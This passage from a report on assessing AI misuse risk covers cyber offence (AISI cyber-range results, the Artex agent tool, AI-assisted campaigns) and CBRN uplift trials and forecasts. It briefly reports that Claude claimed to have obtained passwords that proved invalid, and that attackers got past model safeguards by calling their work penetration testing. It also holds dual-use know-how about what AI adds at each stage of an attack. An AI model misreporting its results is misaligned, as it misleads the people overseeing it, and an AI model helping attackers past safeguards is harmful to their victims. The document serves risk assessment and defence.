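The estimates rest largely on expert judgement, because no data directly links a test score to the number of criminals who will attack next year. Some of these judgements are poor. In the ransomware study, one expert who was asked how much AI would help attackers gave a figure three times lower than the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

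A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the SaferAI team's blog post about its work, made the more serious objection that a model that treats its inputs as independent misses how they affect one another. For example, attacks may multiply once criminals find them profitable, and defenders may spend more once their losses grow. The commenter would rather describe the AI to experts and ask them directly how much damage it will do, since they can then allow for anything they think is important.

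The team agreed that its models are too static. It replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer one broad question may be imagining quite different attacks. The commenter answered that agreement on narrow questions can hide disagreement about how to combine the answers. That seems right, but a provider choosing safeguards needs to know which misusers and which steps create the risk, and a single total doesn't show that.

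Halstead and Righetti tried both approaches. When they asked directly for the total damage from worms in a year, the median expert estimate rose from about $15 billion without the new AI capability to $67 billion with it, and the median superforecaster estimate rose from $10 billion to $33 billion. The estimates without the capability are roughly ten times what past attacks would suggest, and Halstead and Righetti find them implausible. But the direct estimates of how much AI would multiply the risk were all between about two and five. This agreement suggests that experts are better at judging how much a model changes a risk than how large the risk was to begin with, though the evidence is modest because the same small group gave these answers after reading the same briefing.

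Expert review can catch some bad inputs. In an experiment described in their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, along with the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. The experiment involved only one reviewer, and spotting a false number is easier than supplying a correct one, but a similar test seems hard to run on a one-word score such as "moderate".

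The SaferAI team compares its work to the first major study of nuclear reactor risk, which the US regulator published in 1975. Critics attacked the study's probabilities, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events added more to the risk than the huge failures regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 began with such events. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because criminals adapt to new safeguards and reactor valves don't, so an AI provider has to revise its estimate more often.

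Rough inputs can be enough for some decisions. Suppose a provider thinks there are between 250 and 1,000 criminal crews, whose added harm would then be between €50 million and €200 million a year. If the provider decided in advance to accept up to €500 million a year from this group, it doesn't need a better count. If its limit is €150 million, the decision depends on the count, and the provider should improve its evidence or strengthen its safeguards before release.

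## How is misuse for cyberattacks assessed?

Of the four specified risks, cyber offence is probably the easiest to test. A tester can build a copy of a company's network, let a model attack it and see how far it gets, without a laboratory or human volunteers. Providers can also compare the results with real attacks, and the number involving AI had grown a lot by the end of 2026.

### What the definition covers

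Samwald and colleagues define cyber offence as risks from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. The word "enabling" means that a model can pose this risk just by helping someone else carry out such an attack.

The definition sets no threshold for how large or sophisticated an attack must be. Read strictly, it covers only attacks that are both, which excludes a mass campaign of crude phishing messages and a sophisticated break-in at a single ministry. Its second sentence supports a broader reading, because it includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve, and either is enough. A provider therefore can't ignore a model's effect on unskilled criminals just because each of their attacks is simple.

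Lower barriers and greater impact change different parts of the formula for added harm. Lower barriers increase the number of actors and improve the weaker ones' chance of success, while greater impact means more harm per successful attack or more attempts by the same people. The Code's examples include "exploit generation", which used to require rare skill, and "attack scaling", which used to require a lot of labour.

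### Where a model helps an attacker

Most attacks on organisations go through similar stages, and attackers run short of different things at each one. This is a simplified outline:

| Stage | What usually holds attackers back | What a model can save them |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | Time | Searching an organisation's systems and suppliers for weak points |
| Getting in | Skill | Finding a flaw or an exposed password, and adapting after a failed attempt |
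| Moving through the network | Skill and patience | Combining clues from many machines and trying every route |
| Taking or locking data | Labour | Sorting large numbers of files to find the valuable ones |
| Making money from it | Contacts and trust | Writing and translating messages, but not much else |

Since the summer of 2026, attackers have been able to download software that links most of these stages. The best-known example is Artex, a free tool made for penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a client's network with permission. It works with any language model, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). The user describes a goal in ordinary words, and AI agents carry it out with very little further help.

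The Code's elicitation rule now requires testers to run a model with supporting software at least as good as Artex, because the relevant misusers can get Artex for free.

### What the UK's tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, publishes some of the most detailed test results. It uses two kinds of test.

One type of test is a set of self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a single system. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the time horizon of the best models doubled every 4.7 months between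 late 2024 and February 2026. At that rate, it grows nearly sixfold in a year. AISI's previous estimate, a doubling every eight months, implied growth of less than threefold.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from spring 2026, did better than even the faster trend predicted, and the test could barely measure their abilities. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

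The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network on which the model has to carry out a whole attack.

| Range | Conditions | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network; the attacker already has access; 32 steps | Mythos Preview 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Also undefended, with access already gained | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
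| Zero Energy | Hardened network with automated protection and no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra every completed run, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

The Mythos Preview figures are for a later version of the model. An earlier version completed The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A provider that updates a model without changing its name should therefore not assume the old test results still hold.

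The Zero Energy result, from 1 December 2026, is the strongest evidence so far. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. A security firm helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The models started with a network connection but no passwords, and AISI gave them no guidance beyond the goal of taking control of the research department's Windows computers. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges.

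The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. (The five hours in the title of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, presumably refers to the fastest run.) An amateur with up to $1,000 to spend, the lowest level on RAND's scale of attackers, could pay for five runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median cost. But AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026), and an amateur with an ordinary account would first have to get round them.

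Several things made Zero Energy easier than a well-run company network. Nobody was watching for alarms or responding to them. One of Windows' protective features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers had no security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The range didn't include cloud services, which most organisations use.

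Other limits could make the result an underestimate, since AISI thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model could all improve performance. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is what a provider most needs to know for the formula. A model that succeeds alone would presumably help a novice a great deal, but the gain for a professional group could be large or small.

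Open-weight models are some months behind closed ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight Chinese model with the version of Mythos that Anthropic released in June. The two models did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger defences, and neither completed AISI's hardest range. The Chinese developer published its model's weights in November, so people who couldn't get access to Mythos 5 got something comparable about five months later.

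### Did Anthropic exaggerate what Mythos can do?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model too dangerous for general release. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme costing over $100 million, so that they could repair important software before other developers built similarly capable models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*, Mythos has found more than 10,000 serious, previously unreported flaws across every major operating system and web browser.

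Sceptics thought the claims about Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities were partly hype. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives one of their arguments, which is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. GPT-5.5 came out within about a month of Mythos Preview, and Axios reported that it did better than Mythos on a range of shorter hacking exercises.

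The comparison gives good reason not to treat Mythos as unique, but little reason to doubt that it is dangerous. AISI, which has no product to sell, found that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks without human help, and the model was the first to complete The Last Ones. If a second company reached the same level within weeks, Anthropic mainly overestimated how long defenders would have before others caught up.

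The figure of 10,000 flaws needs more caution because an attacker can use a flaw only if it is exploitable in practice and the intended victim hasn't fixed it. The figure is therefore better evidence of Mythos's ability to search a huge amount of software than of the number of attacks it would make possible.

### Campaigns that used AI

In 2025 Anthropic published two early reports of cyberattacks that used Claude. The first, in August, described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The second, in November, described a group, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, that had tried to break into about 30 organisations using Claude and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic had noticed the activity on its own service and banned the accounts. It estimated that Claude had done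 80 to 90% of the work, although Claude had also reported obtaining passwords that turned out to be invalid. Some outside researchers doubted that the model had been so independent and complained that Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces others would need to check its report.

Artex has made such campaigns less dependent on any one company's model. A Chinese security engineer released it in the summer of 2026 and removed it in October after reports of misuse, but copies and a commercial version are still available. The engineer denies any responsibility for crimes committed with it. The known campaigns include:

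| Target | Who was responsible | Known extent |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial institutions | Attackers who wanted money | Personal data of about 67,000 people stolen |
| Customers of ConnectWise, a US maker of IT management software | Chinese state-backed group, according to Microsoft | Attempts to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' accounts |
| Owners of paid access to AI models | Several groups linked to China, according to Amazon | Large-scale theft of access keys |
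| European Commission | Not named | Personnel systems reportedly disrupted for over ten days |

The first two figures come from the FBI's alert of 13 November, which Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints. The FBI reports that Artex can automate everything from studying the target to copying out its data, and that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. It doesn't estimate what share of the work the AI did in each campaign.

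The Commission detected the first signs of the attack on its systems on 22 October and confirmed it four weeks later. It was the first time the EU had reported a cyberattack that used an AI tool, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026). Staff had trouble with payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, though some of this disruption may have come from the Commission taking several services offline to protect them. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission knew of no ransom demand and had found no sign of a broad breach of staff data. The Commission didn't name the tool, but the news outlet Politico reported that the EU's cyber response team had identified it as Artex.

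Experts disagree about how much these tools add. The FBI thinks Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC found that attackers were exploiting only known weaknesses, and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. But the NCSC also thinks the tools make attackers more capable, because they work faster, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. The two agencies are probably describing the same change, since attackers who work faster can reach many more targets without new techniques.

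The attacks are fairly easy to notice because an agent that tries everything sets off many alarms, and some attackers leave the word "artex" in the traffic they send. But the agents work so fast that defenders struggle to keep up, and the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) describes similar campaigns with tools other than Artex since at least October, including against government and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" is the FBI's label for this kind of AI and doesn't mean that the attackers have a more powerful model than anyone else.

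### Are these attacks specific to the most advanced models?

The FBI examined Artex installations under attackers' control and found that most used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash models. Attackers liked that these were inexpensive and reasonably capable, and saw no sign of safeguards as long as they presented the work as penetration testing. This complicates the assessment under the AI Act, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A provider of a much stronger model could argue that the attacks of autumn 2026 show what criminals can do without its model.

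Cyber offence is on the compulsory list, so signatories must assess the risk regardless of this argument. The argument could still affect the result, because a provider that includes the harm attackers already do with DeepSeek in the baseline will calculate a smaller added risk for its own model.

In Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt to break into a hardened network, while its successors succeeded in every completed run, so this ability seems to be specific to the newest models. The known Artex campaigns mostly exploited weaknesses that good security practice would have removed. An organisation that follows the NCSC's advice is fairly safe from those attacks, but might not be safe from someone using GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards. No public case yet shows a criminal doing this, so a provider has to estimate the risk from tests.

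### Number, capacity and motivation in cybercrime

Cybercrime differs from terrorism in all three factors. There are many more actors, most of them want money, and a lack of skill has been one of the main things holding them back.

The number of actors is still hard to estimate. In early November, researchers found over 1,600 Artex control panels visible from the internet. Some may belong to legitimate testers, one gang may run several, and an unknown number of other panels are hidden behind firewalls. A provider could use the figure as evidence of widespread interest, but shouldn't enter it in the formula as the number of criminals.

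Attackers' capacity is changing fastest. Amazon's investigators found that Artex lets smaller groups run more intrusions at once than they could before. In the formula, this raises both the number of attempts and the chance of success.

Motivation is the most stable factor. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers AI unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Even so, criminals who want money as much as before can turn to new victims when costs fall. Suppose an attack on a small firm takes €10,000 of a professional's time and has a one in ten chance of earning a €20,000 ransom. The average income is €2,000, so the attack isn't worthwhile. If a model cuts the cost to €200, it becomes profitable. A provider that used past victims to predict future ones would overlook these firms.

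The price of using a model may not restrain criminals much either. In the campaign Amazon investigated, attackers stole keys to other people's AI accounts and used them to search for more keys at the account holders' expense. The NCSC also mentions illegal resellers of model access. Both practices distort a provider's records, because a criminal may look like a long-standing customer. Banning a stolen account may mainly hurt its owner.

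### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders have clearly gained a lot. In November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, pointed out that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in one month. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), experts hadn't seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited flaws at that time.

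Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This is consistent with the earlier statement, because software companies were repairing newly discovered flaws, while attackers were using AI to find forgotten keys, unprotected services and other old weaknesses. A software update can't protect a password that an employee left in a public file. The record number of repairs therefore shows that AI is helping software makers, but a hospital with poor security may benefit very little.

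Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes a September blog post in which Chismon argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's agent can try something risky and fail without serious consequences. If a defender's agent wrongly shuts down a hospital's booking system, patients suffer, so the hospital will want a person to approve the decision. That takes time, and attackers who need less than three hours may finish before anyone approves a response. But in November, Chismon and two colleagues wrote that good security practice can prevent nearly everything the NCSC has seen, so the imbalance may be partly due to organisations that haven't taken basic security measures.

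A patch also protects only the people who install it, and earlier research suggests that many take months to do so. In the meantime, an attacker can study the patch to learn where the flaw was. A provider that wants to include defensive benefits in its estimate should therefore look for evidence that likely victims have become harder to attack, rather than rely on the number of flaws its model has found.

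### How Europe responded to Mythos

EU institutions learned about Mythos early but had to wait five months to test it. Anthropic first gave access mainly to US partners, including government agencies and several banks, and also let AISI test the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its own new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic had just declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

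Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in June, but the two sides still had to agree on the conditions. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that they were discussing how to keep the access secure and how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

Europe's dependence became more obvious in June, when the US government required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its Mythos and Fable models. The government lifted the restriction after the company worked to address its concerns. According to German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Anthropic found that every model it tested could reproduce the hacking technique that had led to the restriction. If so, the restriction kept European defenders from using the models without keeping the technique from attackers. On 7 July, the Commission proposed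 a plan for AI and cybersecurity (Euronews, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, 2026). A week later, members of the Parliament questioned an Anthropic employee at a hearing about the security of the company's products (IAPP, *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*).

In September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). Anthropic already had a newer version by then, Mythos 5.1, but ENISA didn't receive it (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*). Because the best models' abilities double every few months, a three-month delay can make test results out of date before the tests begin.

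Britain, which is outside the EU, had results from Mythos Preview in April, and its agencies have reacted faster. On the day AISI published the Zero Energy result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

ENISA's access to Mythos is also separate from supervision under the AI Act. ENISA joined Project Glasswing, a voluntary programme for finding and fixing flaws, whereas the AI Office is responsible for judging whether a provider has assessed its model properly. The Act's duties apply to models placed on the EU market, so a provider that offered a dangerous model only to selected American customers could argue that it didn't have to give the AI Office a Model Report. Criminals who stole one of those customers' access keys could still use the model to attack a hospital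 in Lyon.

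## How is misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons assessed?

Testers can't rehearse a biological attack the way they rehearse a cyberattack, so providers use harmless substitutes, such as exam questions, written plans and laboratory work with safe materials. They then have to judge how much they can infer about a real attempt from the results.

### Attacks, accidents and barriers to entry

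Samwald and colleagues define CBRN risk as the risk from "enabling" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear "attacks or accidents". Unlike the definition of cyber offence, which refers to large-scale, sophisticated attacks, this definition doesn't specify scale or sophistication. A provider therefore can't leave out a scenario just because few people would die in it.

As with cyber offence, the definition includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" or significantly increasing the impact. For these weapons, either can happen at any stage from design to use. Lower barriers matter for people who couldn't have made a weapon without the model, while greater impact matters for experts who already could, but can make a more harmful one with its help.

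Anthropic's two thresholds follow roughly the same division. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches "CB-2" if it could replace the rare experts whose talent is the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. A trial with novices provides good evidence about the lower threshold but little about the higher one.

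The Code doesn't specify how much a barrier has to fall for the change to be "significant". Knowledge is only one barrier, alongside manual skill, materials, money and the fear of arrest, so a provider needs to consider which of them stops the people in its scenario.

The word "accidents" covers people who mean no harm. An amateur biologist might follow a model's bad advice and infect the neighbours, or a student might skip a safety step because the model left it out. A filter that looks for signs of malicious intent wouldn't flag either of them.

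### Why biology gets most of the attention

A pathogen can spread from person to person, so the harm isn't limited by how much of it the attacker makes. Chemical and radiological attacks mostly hurt people near the release, and hurting many more takes much more material. A nuclear weapon could kill on the scale of an epidemic, but it needs material that states guard closely and that a chatbot can't supply. Biologists use much of the same equipment for medicine and for dangerous work, so knowledge and skill probably make up more of what a would-be attacker lacks.

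Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers chemical risk in one short section and devotes its expert red-teaming and two human trials to biology. Chemistry also carries risk. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), from MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that a drug-discovery AI tool, set to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, generated 40,000 in six hours. The tool was specialised, though, and someone would still have had to make the molecules. The Code requires signatories to assess all four kinds of weapon, so a provider with excellent biology tests still has to examine chemical, radiological and nuclear risks.

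### How testers measure uplift

The simplest method is to give the model an exam. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) reports that the leading model in 2025 did better than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities.

Because the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats it as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Beam's scores aren't directly comparable with results on the full test, because its developers used only the 107 questions, out of 279, that don't need images.

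Tests also go out of date. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information about models, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to matter most for real risks. A provider relying on an old, easy test could wrongly conclude that its new model is no more dangerous than the last.

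In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and judge how much its answers would help an attacker. They can follow up on worrying answers and notice dangers that no exam covers. But without a comparison group, they can't easily tell how much of that help an attacker could have found elsewhere.

Uplift trials provide that comparison by giving a model to some participants and only the internet to others. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic, with running one. OpenAI had run one with GPT-4 in 2024, but the institute was presumably looking at newer models. In Anthropic's trial, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had a version of Claude without safeguards, and the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

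In a broader study by Zhang and colleagues, 10 people without a science background and 47 with one worked on eight sets of written and computer tasks and could use several models at once.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a real laboratory whether language models help novices do biology work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked with a harmless virus on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could search the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling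 DNA and producing the virus.

| Study | Participants | Task | Result with a model, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Written questions about creating a biological threat | Accuracy up by 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students; not statistically significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Written plan for acquiring a weapon | Scores about 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4 |
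| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Written and computer tasks, up to 13 hours each | 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% without (ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |

The interval in the last row is very wide: the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the models of 2025 didn't help at all, though it is better evidence that they didn't turn most novices into competent virologists.

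Some results also suggested that models helped modestly. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with models than without. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

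Companies have since tested people who know much more. In trials for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 64% of the available points on written planning tasks with a model and 37% with only the internet, although even the best plans weren't fully workable. These experts are closer to the people in a CB-2 scenario. There seems to be no published trial of whether models help experts with laboratory work. This is a serious gap because experts start much closer to success and may need less help to reach it.

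### Why is the help so much smaller at the bench?

Experts write exam questions in precise technical language, but a novice often doesn't know what to ask or whether the answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants given models never uploaded a picture of their work, and those who used the models more did no better on the cell task.

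Some skills are also hard to convey in text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because they could watch somebody do the work. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, examined how participants had assembled DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people with access to models as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them made the correct product. The participants' notebooks showed that poor lab technique did not explain all 44 failures. Many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 had used the right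 pieces and a method that could have worked.

Among the people who chose the correct pieces, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded at the hands-on step, compared with 21% on the original count. The higher figure may overstate the success rate, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at everything else. Still, choosing the pieces is a computer task, and models can get better at it without anyone gaining laboratory skills.

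Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and cope better with badly written questions. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites work in which current models gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete one DNA design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

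These results concern the advice and don't show whether novices now succeed more often when they follow it. Another laboratory trial could test that. According to METR (2026), the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year of dedicated work. A provider that releases a new model every few months can't wait that long, so it will usually have to combine new exam results with a trial of another developer's older model.

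### Is hands-on skill still the bottleneck?

Many scientists think existing precautions are enough, according to MIT Technology Review. The sceptics' case rests largely on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from practice and find hard to write down. They argue that even if a model explains every step, a novice will still contaminate the sample, misjudge the result and not know what went wrong. The novice also has to find a laboratory and materials without attracting attention. The 2025 trial seems to support the sceptics, especially since the organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials.

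Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, whereas diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but claim that the simplest route to misuse doesn't need it.

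The evidence for the first half of this reply is good. Over half of the trial participants who worked without models learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected beginners to find hard. Jia and colleagues also point to the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly competition in engineering biology. These figures are less convincing because most of those students had teachers, whom a lone attacker lacks. The second half is harder to check with public evidence. Only five of the 76 people without models completed all three core tasks, and the trial didn't ask them to join the steps together or set up their own laboratory.

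Materials and equipment may also become less of an obstacle. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, finds that automated laboratories, including ones that customers use remotely, are removing the need for years of hands-on training. The companies that run these laboratories could check orders, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents beat the median expert on tasks that included evading the screening of DNA orders. If so, a model provider shouldn't assume that laboratories or DNA suppliers will catch an attacker.

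Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. When a test launch apparently failed, the group came back within hours to ask why. Rockets aren't CBRN weapons, and the group already had equipment and expertise. The case is still relevant because most of the trials measure whether a model helps somebody get started, and this group mainly wanted help with its next attempt.

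### What the record of attempts can and can't show

Very few people outside governments have seriously tried to cause mass harm with a pathogen. In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in Oregon and made more than 700 people ill, but nobody died. Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons before its sarin attack but killed no one with them. Of the three best-known cases, only the anthrax letters, which the FBI attributed to an army scientist, caused deaths. The two cults had money and laboratories, so skill seems to have mattered a great deal, although three cases are too few to show that it always will.

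Providers sometimes use the record of past attacks as a base rate, the frequency to expect if nothing changes. For mass-casualty attacks, this record is very weak evidence. No deliberate release has killed 100,000 people in the past 50 years. If the true chance were 0.3% a year, there would be an 86% probability of seeing none in that time. At 1.5% a year, the probability would still be 47%, and even at nearly 6% it would be one in 20. The record is therefore enough to rule out a very high risk, but not to distinguish between the levels that providers argue about. It also leaves out attempts that failed unnoticed or that governments kept secret.

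Company records add a little evidence. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. A grant applicant probably has a laboratory and colleagues, but the request alone doesn't show whether this applicant was a scientist with poor judgement, a cover for a weapons programme or neither.

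The three factors therefore combine very differently than they do for cybercrime, because attempts are rare, nearly all of them fail, and a single success could kill more people than all the failures together. If ten people a year make a serious attempt, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of starting an epidemic, the total risk is about 0.1% a year. A model that makes each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed raises the risk to 0.14%. If the model also encourages another 90 people to try, with the same chance of success, the risk rises to 1.4%. These figures are invented except for the 1.4 multiplier, which is the laboratory trial's estimate for a single task. In this example, the extra attempts add far more risk than the help each person gets, but no uplift trial measures how many more people would try.

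### What forecasters expect

Because the record is limited, researchers have asked people to estimate the risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. It fell back to about 0.4% if DNA orders also had to be screened and proprietary models had strong safeguards.

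The forecast suggests that safeguards could remove most of the added risk if they work and attackers can't use an unprotected model instead. It covers accidents such as laboratory leaks as well as misuse, because both are "human-caused". That fits the Code's definition, but a provider shouldn't enter the whole 0.3% as the risk from malicious actors.

A later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the laboratory trial's results before they came out. The median prediction was that 12% of novices without models and 27% of novices with models would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest to the actual results, predicting 8% and 16%. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

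After learning the real results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. They put the risk at 0.7% when asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of people with AI models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. They therefore expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

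In the first round, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Participants agreed more in the second round, but they had seen each other's forecasts by then, which can increase agreement without improving accuracy. A provider can use these surveys to check whether its own estimate is far from other forecasts, but it would be hard to justify releasing a model because the median was 0.2% rather than 0.3%.

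### Stronger safeguards as a precaution

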